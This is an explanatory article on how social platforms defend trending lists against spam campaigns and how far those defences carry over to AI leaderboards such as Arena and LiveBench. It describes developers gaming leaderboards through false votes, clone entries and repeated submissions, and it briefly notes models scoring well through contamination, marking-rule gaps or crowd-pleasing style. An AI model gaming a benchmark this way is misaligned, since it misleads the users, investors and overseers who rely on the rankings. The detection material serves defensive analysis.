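# How platforms protect trending lists from spam campaigns, and how far the same defences protect AI leaderboards

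## What are trending lists and AI leaderboards, and what counts as gaming them?

A trending list is a public list of the topics whose activity on a social platform has risen most above its usual level. The best-known one belongs to Twitter, now X, which introduced it in the summer of 2008. An AI leaderboard publicly ranks AI models by score. AI models are the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The operator of a trending list or leaderboard is whoever runs it.

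A top position brings attention and often money, so trending lists and AI leaderboards both attract people who want one without earning it. On trending lists, these are mostly spammers, advertisers and political organisers. On AI leaderboards, they are mainly developers, the companies and groups that build models and enter them. Platforms have had more than fifteen years of practice at keeping such people off trending lists, while the largest AI leaderboard has existed only since 2023.

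### What a trending list ranks

A trending list shows topics that are gaining attention, though many people take it for a list of the most popular ones. In 2010 users suspected Twitter of blocking #wikileaks, which was all over the platform but missing from the list. Twitter replied that it had blocked nothing. Its algorithm compared each topic's activity with a baseline, the level expected from the topic's past, and talk of WikiLeaks, though plentiful, was not growing fast enough against that baseline to trend. Some of the same terms had trended earlier, when the talk was new.

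So a singer who gets 100,000 posts from fans every day may never appear on the list, while a village probably will if posts about it jump from five an hour to 2,000. X still says its list shows topics that are popular now, not ones that have been popular for a while or daily. It adds that the number of posts is only one factor. X tailors the list to each user by default, but anyone can switch to the list for a location.

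Ranking by rise keeps the list fresh, but it also helps spammers. A new hashtag has a baseline of about zero, so a short burst of posts looks like an enormous rise. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers in Turkey exploited this. They posted a hashtag in unison from tens of thousands of compromised accounts (real people's accounts that someone else uses without permission) and deleted the posts within seconds. The hashtag still trended, even though hardly any posts containing it remained.

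### Two kinds of AI leaderboard

A vote-based leaderboard ranks models by users' choices between two anonymous answers. The largest is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and announced its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527, seven points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model.

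A fixed-test leaderboard ranks models without votes, by their score on a set of tasks with a marking rule. One current example is LiveBench, whose coding score combines writing programs from scratch with completing unfinished ones. Its operator rewrites the questions from time to time so that models cannot recite memorised answers. In late August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 83.94, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Some fixed tests are much smaller. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, ranks models on 21 tasks, with 63 runs in all. In September two models tied for first with 58 runs solved.

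Several kinds of readers use these tables. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers and investors treat the rankings as a credible sign of quality. The Japanese bank MUFG printed Arena's top five for every July since 2023 in *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), and the research institute Epoch AI republishes Arena's web programming ranking as *Text Arena (Coding)*.

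Gamblers also have a reason to move a ranking, even if they haven't built a model. The betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi settle monthly contracts on "the best AI model" by checking who is first on Arena's text leaderboard. Polymarket's contract for December 2025 drew $36.3 million in trades and the one for October 2026 drew $4.2 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

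### How votes become a score

A fixed test produces a score directly. Votes need more work, because a model that beat weak opponents 70% of the time may be worse than one that beat strong opponents 55% of the time. Arena's answer is the Bradley–Terry score, a strength number fitted to each model so that the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

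P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The operator finds the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the numbers, one per model, that make the users' votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

Arena first used a different method, the Elo system from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that then ran the site, explains why Arena switched. Chess players improve and decline, but most models stay the same once released, and the operator has every past vote. A method that ignores the order of the votes therefore gives steadier scores. This works only if the model does stay the same. LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, and from then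 on each version needed its own entry.

Arena kept the chess scale for the published numbers, on which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. Written for that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

According to RTS Arena, an unrelated leaderboard for game-playing models, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

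In November 2026, the top two text models on Arena scored 1,527 and 1,520. The gap is 7, so the exponent is −7/400, or −0.0175. Ten to that power is about 0.961, and 1/1.961 is 0.51, so the first model should beat the second 51 times in 100. It should beat the fifteenth, at 1,493, about 55 times in 100. Hays and colleagues found a similarly small advantage in March 2026, when the top model beat the twentieth 58% of the time.

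These margins are very small. Distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from an even match with reasonable confidence takes something like 10,000 direct votes, but a typical pair of models on Arena has tens or hundreds. The fit also uses each model's votes against all the others, which helps a good deal. Beside each rank, Arena publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst places the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. But a bank's top-five table omits the spread, and Polymarket pays out on a single winner.

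### Four ways to game a leaderboard

There are four ways to get a model ranked higher on an AI leaderboard than its ability warrants: false or slanted votes, many entries from one developer, repeated attempts against the same hidden test, and a single genuine entry that scores well without having the ability the leaderboard is meant to measure.

False votes are the form of leaderboard gaming most similar to trend spam. They usually come from fake accounts, many of them run by a single person or group, which the security literature calls Sybils. The voter has to work out which of the two anonymous answers comes from the favoured model, and then votes for it regardless of quality. A real person with one account can also cast a biased vote if they recognise a model's style and like the company that made it. When scores are close, a small number of these votes can change the ranking. Suppose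 a model has 10,000 votes and has won half of them against opponents of equal strength. If the operator filtered out none of them, another 200 votes in the model's favour would raise its win rate to 51% and its score by about 7 points, which is the gap between first and second place.

A developer who submits many entries exploits luck instead. Some of these entries may be clones, which are identical or nearly identical copies of a model entered as separate models. Each copy collects its own votes, so their scores can differ by chance, and the developer can point to whichever copy ranks higher. Hays and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers entered identical copies of a model on Arena and one ranked several places above the other. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlapped, so the scores didn't show that either copy was better, but someone looking only at the ranks would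 have thought one was.

Fixed-test leaderboards often rely on a hidden test set, questions that the operator keeps secret from developers. Developers can still learn something about the test from every score they receive. Even without using that information, they can gain by submitting many times and keeping the best result. For example, if a test has 63 independent runs and a model has a 90% chance of solving each, one attempt will solve about 57 on average, while the best of ten attempts will average about 60. On the Ruby on Rails table, 60 would have meant sole first place. A developer who also adjusts the model after each score can gain more than repeated attempts alone would give.

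The last way to game a leaderboard works with a single account, entry and attempt. The model may have met the test questions or their answers in its training data, which is called contamination. It may exploit a gap in the marking rule. On a vote-based leaderboard, it may have learned to write the kind of answer that people like at a glance. These are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people aim at it. LiveBench's rewritten questions defend against memorised answers but do little about the other two problems.

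### Where fraud begins

Some efforts to climb a ranking are fraud, which deceives the operator or breaks its rules. Others are permitted optimisation, which aims at the ranking itself but stays within the rules. Others are honest improvement, where the thing being ranked gets better or more popular and rises in rank as a result.

Some cases on a trending list are easy to classify. If one person creates fifty accounts to push a hashtag, that is fraud, which X's manipulation policy, *Authenticity* (2025), explicitly forbids. If a singer's fans agree to post about her birthday at eight o'clock, each from one account and in their own words, that is permitted optimisation, because X allows people to coordinate "authentically" in support of a cause. If thousands of strangers post the name of the same city after an earthquake and it trends, the list is working as intended.

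The hard cases fall between the first two. During India's 2019 election, organisers for the governing party, the BJP, used WhatsApp groups to send volunteers a bank of ready-made tweets, which the volunteers posted from their own accounts at a set time. Schlessinger and colleagues count 75 of these campaigns, 62 of which trended nationally on the day. The accounts were real, and the volunteers' enthusiasm may have been too. These were still coordinated campaigns in the sense that matters to an operator, because many accounts acted together to make something look more popular than it was. X's current policy appears to allow the coordination but not the repeated posting of near-identical text.

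On an AI leaderboard, voting for one's own model from fake accounts is fraud, and so is showing voters one model and releasing another under the same name. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one the public will get, and Arena removes the model if it differs. The same rules permit a developer to optimise by testing several unreleased variants under codenames, seeing the scores privately and then deciding which to release. An example of honest improvement is when a developer trains a model that writes working code more often, enters it once and wins more votes.

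Of the four ways of gaming a leaderboard, only false votes are plainly fraud. The other three can happen within the rules, in the open, and under the developer's own name. This makes social platforms' defences harder to borrow, because many of them exist to find accounts that pretend to be independent people, and a company that enters six versions of its model under its own name isn't pretending to be anyone else.

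### Why compare them

Trending lists and AI leaderboards are still worth comparing, because both are public rankings that change the behaviour they measure. Schlessinger and colleagues estimated the size of this effect directly for trending lists. They took 418 Turkish and 75 Indian hashtags that campaigns had pushed artificially, excluded the campaigns' own posts, and estimated how many further posts appeared because the hashtag was on the list. New posts rose by 60 to 130% within five minutes of a hashtag trending, but that was only about one extra post a minute. Staged hashtags were the right choice for the study because no outside event was driving the posts, but they may also be duller than real news, so the effect could be larger for topics people care about.

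The evidence is less clear for AI leaderboards. In June 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, told its users that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released". An operator has good reason to talk up its influence, especially if it sells evaluations to developers. But LMArena's testing rules make the claim plausible, because if developers see how users voted on several variants before choosing one, those votes can influence which one they release.

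A topic that trends falsely attracts some real posts and so becomes a little more popular, whereas ranking a model first does not make it any better at programming. The effects of gaming can also last longer on a leaderboard. Trending lists are based on what is rising now, so a fake surge drops off once it ends. A Bradley–Terry score weights old and new votes equally, so a false vote keeps counting until someone finds and removes it.

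## How is a trending list calculated, and which steps resist spam?

Platforms compile trending lists automatically, and most follow a similar order. They collect new posts, remove those that look like spam, count the rest by topic, compare each count with the topic's baseline and rank the topics by the result. Few platforms publish their formula. Instagram's engineers published theirs in a 2015 post, *Trending on Instagram*, shortly after the app began showing trending hashtags in the United States. Instagram may have changed its method since then, but readers can still use the formula to work out what a spam campaign would have scored and which steps would have stopped it.

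### Instagram's formula

Instagram counted the posts carrying each hashtag in five-minute windows and turned the counts into shares. Call a hashtag's current share of posts P and its baseline share P'. Its score is then

S = P × ln(P / P')

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula multiplies how popular the hashtag is now (P) by how unusual that is (the logarithm of P/P'). If a hashtag is exactly at its baseline, P/P' is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 however many people are using it. The logarithm also keeps rare hashtags from winning by too much. A share ten times the baseline multiplies P by 2.3, while a share 1,000 times the baseline multiplies it by only 6.9.

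For the baseline, Instagram's engineers tried the same hour a week earlier, then regression models, then neural networks. The more complex methods were more accurate, but the engineers chose a simpler one, the hashtag's highest share in the past week. This is stricter than Twitter's 2010 method, which compared a topic with its level on an average day. Under Twitter's method, a hashtag that surges every evening could look new every evening, while on Instagram it would have to beat its own best evening of the week. Instagram's rule also stops a spammer from repeating a campaign with the same hashtag, though the spammer can still invent another one. If 2,000 posts push a hashtag onto the list on Monday, another 2,000 on Tuesday will score about zero, because Monday's peak is now the baseline.

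An unused hashtag has a baseline of zero, which would make the formula divide by zero, so Instagram set a minimum baseline of three posts an hour. The engineers chose three to save memory. Most hashtags never exceed that rate, so Instagram could discard their counters, which cut the memory needed by more than 90%. The minimum also limits how unusual a new hashtag can look, though three posts an hour is very low.

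People often want to see photos of an event for a few hours after it ends, when new posts are already falling off. So Instagram also remembered each hashtag's peak score and halved it every two hours:

decayed score = peak score × (1/2)^(hours since the peak / 2)

A hashtag could stay on the list because of its current score or its decayed peak. Instagram dropped hashtags below a minimum score and merged those about the same event, such as #equality and #lovewins. It identified these by how often people used them together, how similar their spellings were and what the captions were about. Merging should make it harder for one campaign to fill several places with variants of a single hashtag, but it happens after scoring, so it doesn't lower a spam hashtag's score.

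### What a campaign of 400 accounts would score

Suppose people publish a million tagged posts an hour, which is a realistic scale given that Instagram received about 70 million photos a day in 2015, or nearly three million an hour. A popular hashtag that usually gets 10,000 posts an hour gets 11,000 this hour, each from a different person. Its share of posts rises from 0.010 to 0.011, and its score is 0.011 × ln(1.1), or about 0.0010.

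Meanwhile, a spammer has 400 fake accounts post five times each on an unused hashtag, for a total of 2,000 posts and a share of 0.002. Because the hashtag is unused, its baseline is the floor of three posts in a million, and its share is about 667 times that. The logarithm of 667 is 6.5, and multiplying it by the share gives a score of about 0.0130. The spam hashtag has less than a fifth as many posts as the popular one but scores twelve times as high. The popular hashtag would need about 19,500 posts in the hour, nearly double its usual number, to match that score.

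Now suppose Instagram had counted only one post per account, and had then also ignored the 320 accounts that were new.

| Hashtag and filter | Posts counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Popular hashtag | 11,000 | 0.0010 |
| Campaign, no filter | 2,000 | 0.0130 |
| Campaign, one post per account | 400 | 0.0020 |
| Campaign, one post per account and no new accounts | 80 | 0.0003 |

The campaign falls below the popular hashtag only when both filters are on. If the platform excluded the new accounts but counted all five posts from each of the other 80, the campaign would still have 400 posts and a score of 0.0020, twice the popular hashtag's.

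The gradual decay makes an unfiltered campaign even more effective for the spammer. If the accounts post for an hour and then stop, the stored peak score takes about seven hours to fall from 0.0130 to 0.0010.

Two possible changes to the formula would lower the campaign's score but still leave it above the popular hashtag's. The first is a longer time window. Instagram's engineers looked at a few hours of data at a time to smooth out random spikes, which also dilutes a short burst. Over three hours, with no other filter, the campaign's score would drop to 0.0036, more than three times the popular hashtag's, and the engineers note that a longer window makes real trends slower to appear. The second is a higher floor. Raising it from three posts an hour to 1,000 would leave the campaign at 0.0014.

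Real news can produce the same numbers as the spam campaign. The village mentioned earlier, where posts jumped from five an hour to 2,000, would score 0.0120 under the original formula, almost exactly as much as the campaign. Any change to the formula that keeps the spam off the list would probably keep the village off too. A formula that rewards novelty will always give high scores to spam on unused hashtags, so the defence has to come mostly from the filters that determine what gets counted.

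The filters make a campaign more expensive because old accounts are harder to get than new ones, but a spammer with enough money or stolen passwords can still run one. In this example, about 240 older accounts posting once each would be enough to match the popular hashtag.

### What platforms leave out of the count

Instagram ran most of its "quality filters" just before the counting step and ignored any post that failed one, but it didn't say what the filters were. Twitter said a little more about the trends system it rebuilt the same year. Engineering manager Zhenghua Li called the rebuild the largest engineering effort on trends since 2008, according to MarTech's *Twitter Is Rolling Out Trends With Descriptions On The Web*. Before counting, the new system filtered out spam, removed near-duplicate posts and limited how much any one user could contribute to a trend.

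Limiting each user's contribution forces a spammer to add accounts rather than posts. Removing near-duplicates forces them to also write different posts, or at least reword them. Neither step does much to stop a large group of real people working from a varied script, like the BJP's volunteers in India.

X's *Trends Recommendations* describes the current system. X breaks the text of each post into phrases, often the names of people, places or organisations, and combines them with facts about the author, such as location and the age of the account. It then removes posts from accounts it doesn't consider credible, such as new accounts with few followers, and filters out swear words. It counts the phrases only after this filtering, over several lengths of time, and scores them with "statistical algorithms" that it doesn't specify.

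Excluding new accounts makes sense because anyone can create 400 accounts quickly, but giving them a history and an audience takes longer. However, the rule may also exclude someone who joins X during an earthquake to post about it. It does little about compromised accounts, the kind the Turkish attackers used, because a real person's account may be years old and have plenty of followers.

After scoring topics for a tailored list, X adds each topic's trend score to a measure of how well the topic matches the user's interests, and gives the match 50% more weight. Even a spam topic with a very high trend score should therefore struggle to reach people who have no interest in anything like it. X then ranks the remaining topics with machine learning models designed to show people what they will click on, which could help a spammer whose topic is lurid enough. Matching topics to users' interests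 does not protect the lists for a location.

Users can also report a trend, but it is unclear how much this helps anyone else. X tells users that reporting a trend as "harmful or spammy" can influence the trends shown across the platform. In an overview further down the same page, its engineers say only that X hides reported trends from the people who reported them.

Limits on each person's contribution are also useful outside social media. According to *FAQ about Google Trends data*, Google Trends, a public tool that charts how often people search for a term, drops repeated searches by the same person over a short period. Such a limit depends on the operator's ability to tell people apart, because 400 fake accounts run by one person count as 400 people until someone connects them.

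### BotMaker and the timing of checks

A filter on a trending list can use only the information the platform has when it calculates the list. Instagram's system produced new scores every five minutes, so if Instagram took an hour to recognise a post as spam, the post could already have helped a hashtag onto the list.

Twitter's *Fighting spam with BotMaker* (2014) describes BotMaker, a system that checked billions of actions a day, including posts, follows and messages, against rules that engineers could edit. Each rule had a condition and an action. A simple rule might refuse any post that contains a known spam link. Another might record, for analysis, accounts that mention strangers and are blocked by them within a day.

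Twitter had two difficulties that email providers mostly avoid. People expect a post to appear at once, whereas an email can arrive half a minute late without anyone noticing, so Twitter had very little time to check each post. Twitter also let outside programs read and write posts through its APIs, and its engineers wrote that this gave spammers almost all the information available to its anti-spam systems.

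Twitter split the checks into three stages:

- A program called Scarecrow ran before a post went up. It had to be fast, so it used simpler checks. It could refuse the post or make the user solve a captcha, a small puzzle meant to be hard for automated programs.
- A program called Sniper ran soon afterwards. Since nobody was waiting for it, it could look up slower information and use machine learning models that were too slow for the first stage.
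- Periodic jobs examined large amounts of data on how users behaved over longer periods. Twitter used these only for models that needed a long history, because relying on them for everything would have been too slow and hard to scale.

For a trending list, the early checks matter most. A post that Scarecrow blocks is never counted. Sniper may catch a post before or after its topic trends, depending on how quickly Sniper and the trend calculation run. The periodic jobs will usually run too late to stop an hour-long campaign, but they can remove its accounts before the next one. Most of these checks examine one post or account at a time, so finding groups of accounts that act together takes additional methods.

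Twitter reported that spam fell by 55% when it turned on the checks that run before posting, and that a spam measure fell by 40% after BotMaker launched. It didn't define either measure, and the two figures shouldn't be added together. Both cover spam across the whole platform. If half the posts are blocked, a spammer spreading a link loses about half the audience, but a trending campaign may still succeed with the posts that remain. If Twitter's checks had stopped 55% of the 2,000 posts in the example above, the remaining 900 would still have scored 0.0051 under Instagram's formula, five times the popular hashtag's score.

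BotMaker's speed may have helped more against trending campaigns than the average fall in spam it produced. Twitter's engineers had needed hours or days to change the anti-spam code. With BotMaker, they could respond to a new attack in minutes, fast enough to interrupt a campaign.

A spammer who sees that a post was refused can, however, change the wording or the account and try again until one goes through. Google sometimes avoids this by leaving searches it has identified as manipulation in its Trends data, since removing them would show the people responsible that they had been caught. Google can do this because it presents Google Trends as an imperfect sample of searches. A social platform that did the same with its trending list would show people the spam.

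### Approval by a person

A platform can also have someone review a topic before it appears. Mastodon, free software that many independent groups use to run their own social media servers, does this by default. When Mastodon introduced its page of trending posts, hashtags and news, its founder promised that nothing would appear there until one of the server's moderators had reviewed it (Rochko, 2022, *Mastodon 3.5*).

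Mastodon has good reason to want a person involved, because its formula for hashtags is even more generous to new ones than Instagram's. JohannesBuchner (2024), a user who spent an hour finding the formula in the code, complained in *Transparency of popularity scoring algorithm used in trending posts, hashtags, people, news* that the official documentation was vague. For hashtags, the code compares the number of accounts using the hashtag today with the number yesterday:

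score = (today − yesterday)² / yesterday

If nobody used it yesterday, the code puts 1 in place of 0. As on Instagram, the score then decays from its peak.

Mastodon counts each account once a day, so posting repeatedly doesn't help. In an example from its documentation, eight accounts used a hashtag 20 times in a day, which would count as eight. But the score favours new hashtags, because it is the square of the increase since yesterday divided by yesterday's count. If a popular hashtag goes from 10,000 accounts to 11,000, it scores 1,000² / 10,000, or 100. A new hashtag, with yesterday's count set to 1, needs only 11 accounts to match that, since (11 − 1)² / 1 is also 100. A new hashtag used by the 400 fake accounts would score 159,201, and one used by only the 80 older accounts would score 6,241. Few Mastodon servers have this many people using one hashtag, but on a small server a handful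 of accounts can still give a hashtag the highest score.

Mastodon's code requires a minimum number of accounts to use a hashtag before it can trend, and administrators can change that number. In a modified copy of the software, the file *app/models/trends/tags.rb* sets it at five. The same file excludes posts from accounts that moderators have silenced. It flags a hashtag for review only when its score would put it in the top three, so moderators don't have to look at every hashtag that rises a little.

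A Mastodon administrator can turn off prior review of trends. *How do admins moderate trends on their Mastodon server?*, from the volunteer-oriented guide Fedi.Tips, strongly advises against this because trolls may use several accounts to make something offensive trend. Without prior review, some ordinary users will already have seen the offensive material on the list by the time it is removed after a complaint.

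Having moderators review trends before they appear delays them. At one point Mastodon's developers cut how often moderators were notified of trends awaiting review, from every five minutes to every two hours. A moderator can check sooner, but if nobody does, a hashtag about a fire or a train accident may not appear until most people have heard the news elsewhere. A server whose moderators all live in one time zone will have the same problem every night.

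The work is also hard to keep up. joene, who moderated a Mastodon server, told Rochko that volunteers couldn't be expected to check for new trending posts every few hours, and admitted to approving them all for lack of time. Reviewing this way delays trends without protecting them from spam. Rochko replied that moderators could approve authors and publishers once instead of judging every post or link, so the work would shrink after an initial burst. joene agreed about publishers, but thought that approving authors was like approving all of Mastodon's users one by one, and that checking whether each was legitimate was still a lot of work.

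Mastodon stores a moderator's approval with the hashtag, so the hashtag can trend again without another review. If moderators have approved the name of a city or a political party, a campaign can push it months later without anyone having to check the accounts behind the surge. Even a careful moderator reviewing a new hashtag will mostly judge whether it is offensive or misleading. A harmless-looking product name gives little reason to suspect that one person is behind all of the posts.

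Mastodon limits this damage for posts, but not for hashtags, by letting only one post per account trend at a time, according to Fedi.Tips. The rule is mainly meant to stop popular accounts from dominating the page.

X relies less on human review. It detects millions of trends a day, most of which interest only a few users, so its staff can't review them all in advance. They monitor trends and add explanations, and X says it may temporarily keep a topic off the list until more context is available. This lets most breaking news appear without waiting for a person, but a spam topic can also appear before anyone at X has looked at it.

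## How do platforms tell a coordinated campaign from a genuine crowd?

One way platforms deal with a spammer's 400 accounts is to inspect each account individually and remove the fake ones, using signs such as few real friends or links to known spam. These checks catch fake accounts created in bulk with little effort, but tend to miss compromised accounts and fake accounts whose owners have built up real friends and a history over time.

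Compromised accounts may even be the majority. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reports how attackers got the accounts they used to promote rogue apps on Facebook. Of the accounts that Facebook's security team classified, only 28.6% were fake, while malware had taken over 42.9% and attackers had tricked the owners of another 21.4%. These percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been tiny.

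Behaviour that is normal for one account can also suggest coordination when several accounts do it together. For example, people often change their usernames, but in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same username within five days. That is hard to explain unless the accounts were working together.

### CopyCatch: the same pages at the same times

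Accounts are hard to get, so spammers use the same ones for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a detection system that Facebook built around this weakness. The system's only inputs are which users liked which Pages (the public profiles of businesses, bands and so on) and when.

CopyCatch treats a group as suspicious if at least n users all liked the same m Pages and, for each Page, did so within a window of fixed length. Each Page has its own window, so promoting one Page in January and the next in July doesn't help the spammer. A looser version lets each user miss a few of the Pages.

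Checking every combination of users and Pages would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from thousands of randomly chosen likes and grows a group around each. It keeps the list of Pages fixed while it shifts the time windows to take in more users. Then it keeps the windows fixed and swaps in Pages that more of the group liked within those windows. It repeats these two steps until the group stops improving, or for a set number of rounds.

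Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch caught in February 2013 and found that all 22 involved deceit. Only five were caused by fake accounts, while 13 were caused by malicious browser extensions and the remaining four by other malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent likes and barred the accounts from liking Pages for a month.

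CopyCatch also limits how quickly a group of accounts can add likes. Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 users, five Pages and a window of one week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote could otherwise add 100,000 likes. Under these settings, all 1,000 accounts can safely like the first four Pages. From the fifth Page on, a 20th like within the week would complete a suspicious group, so only 19 accounts can like each Page. The total is 4,000 + 96 × 19, or 5,824 likes, and after that each Page can gain fewer than three more a day. A cleverer spammer might do better, but finding the best strategy involves a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when Facebook built the system.

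On trending lists, the same rule would miss a campaign that pushes one hashtag once, however many accounts join in. CopyCatch could connect the accounts only after they had worked together on several hashtags.

### SynchroTrap: measuring the overlap between accounts

CopyCatch assumes that a user can act on each target only once, which is true of likes but not of posts or logins. Cao and colleagues built SynchroTrap for actions that people can repeat. For each action it records the account, the time and one other thing, which may be the target (such as a Page or a followed account) or the internet address the action came from. Two actions match if they share that third item and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts over a week is then

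similarity = matched actions / (A's actions + B's actions − matched actions)

Suppose two accounts post these hashtags in a week:

| Hashtag | Account A | Account B | Match within an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #dietpill | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:25 | Yes |
| #cheapvpn | Tuesday 14:10 | Tuesday 14:50 | Yes |
| #casino | Wednesday 20:00 | Wednesday 23:00 | No |
| #freephone | Thursday 11:30 | Thursday 11:35 | Yes |
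| #cupfinal | Friday 18:00 | None | No |

A has five actions, B has four, and three match, so their similarity is 3 / (5 + 4 − 3), or 0.5. A football fan who posted #cupfinal at 18:20 on Friday and four unrelated hashtags during the week shares only one action with A, so their similarity is 1 / (5 + 5 − 1), or about 0.11. A threshold of 0.4 would link A to B but not to the fan.

SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds its threshold and treats accounts connected by a chain of links as one group. Two accounts can end up in the same group even if they share no actions. Facebook found that almost all accounts in groups of about 200 or more were malicious, so it ignored smaller groups to protect real users.

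The formula also needs a minimum amount of activity. If two fans each post only once a week, and both use a singer's birthday hashtag at eight o'clock, their similarity is 1. Ignoring accounts with so few actions protects the fans, but it also lets through new accounts that do everything in one burst. Facebook used other tools to detect these bursts by watching for sudden jumps in activity.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Security staff checked random samples of the accounts and confirmed that at least 99% were malicious in each of the five kinds of activity covered. Facebook had not previously detected about 1.9 million of the accounts, though it had no earlier detector to compare with for two of the five activities. These figures show that SynchroTrap rarely flagged legitimate accounts, but they don't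 measure how many campaigns it missed.

SynchroTrap was also too slow to stop an hour-long campaign, as were Twitter's periodic jobs. Its daily comparisons took a few hours, and its weekly grouping took up to about 15 hours.

### FRAUDAR: accounts that hide among normal activity

Spammers can lower their accounts' overall similarity by adding harmless posts. If account A had made 20 more harmless posts that week, its similarity to B would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, about the same as the football fan's. A compromised account already has harmless posts, because its real owner still uses it. SynchroTrap can reduce the problem by comparing activity on one target at a time.

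Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, propose a score that fake accounts cannot lower through camouflage, which means adding links to look normal. The score is calculated from a list of which accounts follow, review or like which targets, without times. In its simplest form, a group's score is the number of links inside it divided by the number of accounts and targets in it. If 100 fake accounts all follow the same 20 customers, the group has 2,000 links and 120 members, so its score is 16.7. If each account also follows 50 celebrities, those links lead outside the group and the score stays at 16.7.

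FRAUDAR gives a link less weight the more popular its target is, because otherwise celebrities and their real followers would also get high suspicion scores. It doesn't reduce the weight of links from very active accounts, because spammers could then lower their own scores by following more people.

FRAUDAR searches for the highest-scoring group by starting with every account and target. It repeatedly removes whichever contributes least to the score, recalculating after each removal, until none remain. It then returns the highest-scoring group it found. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group always has at least half the highest possible score.

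The researchers ran FRAUDAR on a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower network, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It picked out a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of all possible follows between them in place. The researchers then checked samples by hand, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked. They judged 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts. This is good evidence that the group was unusual, but a poor basis for banning everyone in it. Some of the rest may have been fraudsters who left no trace in their posts, and others may have been ordinary people who followed each other a lot.

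### Coordination networks

Likes and follows are only two of the things that accounts can have in common. Pacheco and colleagues set out a more general method:

1. Choose a kind of behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same images.
2. Connect each account to the images it posted, with the option of giving less weight to popular ones.
3. Connect accounts to each other according to how much they share, and keep only the strongest connections, such as the top 0.5%.
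4. Pick out the groups that remain connected, and have a person inspect them.

They tried it on five sets of Twitter data:

| Shared behaviour | Setting | What the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Accounts submitted to a bot-checking site | Name hijacking, and fake fundraising for both sides of US politics |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
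| Hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 accounts over about three months |
| Retweets | Syrian civil war | Groups for and against the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation |
| Posting times | Cryptocurrency trading | Groups promoting coins, some shortly before prices jumped |

The hashtag test is the most relevant to trend spam. It considered only accounts that posted at least five times and used at least five different hashtags in a day, and it linked those that used the same hashtags in the same order. The researchers expected this to work even if a language model reworded every post, because a campaign would probably still use the same hashtags.

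Pacheco and colleagues could run a bot detector on three of the five data sets, and in two of them it rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like. A platform that removed only obvious bots would have left most of those accounts in place.

### When the crowd is real

The largest group in one day of the hashtag data was 404 accounts using an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever someone in the United States died from gun violence, the app posted a message to President Trump from its users' accounts, varying the wording. The method correctly identified these accounts as coordinated. But people who sign up for an app because they want stricter gun laws aren't pretending to hold that view, even if software writes their posts.

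Platforms generally forbid fake identities, automated engagement and paid support that poses as spontaneous, rather than coordination itself. X, for example, allows authentic coordination in support of a cause. In 2012 Facebook defined an illegitimate like as one that "doesn't come from someone truly interested in connecting with a Page", but none of the four detection methods can measure sincerity. One device logging into dozens of accounts can suggest fake identities, and an account posting day and night without a break can suggest automation. Payment is harder to spot because it usually happens off the platform, so a student paid to post a hashtag at a set time looks the same as a fan who does it for free.

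Fans can easily meet the technical definition of a suspicious group. Under CopyCatch's example settings, 20 members of a fan club would qualify if they liked the new Pages of a band's five members in launch week. Beutel and colleagues report that false positives are very rare in practice, because few people like the same Pages at the same times and Facebook chose its settings carefully. False positives are more likely with hashtags, because people use them to talk about the same thing at the same time. The BJP's volunteers in India, who repeatedly posted from a shared script, would probably look as coordinated as a network of stolen accounts.

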